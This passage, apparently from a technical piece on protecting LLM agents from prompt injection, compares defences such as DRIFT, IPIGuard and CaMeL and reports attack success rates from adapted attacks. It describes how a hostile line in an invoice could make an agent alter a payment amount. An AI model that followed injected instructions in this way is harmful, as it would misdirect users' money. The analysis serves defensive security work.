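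Many defences combine both forms of protection. DRIFT uses a language model to judge whether an instruction conflicts with the user's task, and *AutoDojo*'s adapted attacks raised the attack success rate against it on GPT-4o-mini from 2.6 to 6.4 per cent. IPIGuard guarantees that the agent makes no unplanned call that changes anything, but relies on the model to fill in planned calls correctly. Even CaMeL offers only statistical protection for values that a policy allows untrusted text to set. Under the payment policy above, the fraudster can't supply the account, but the amount still comes from the invoice, so a hostile line there could change it from 2,600 to 4,900 if the quarantined model fails to resist it.
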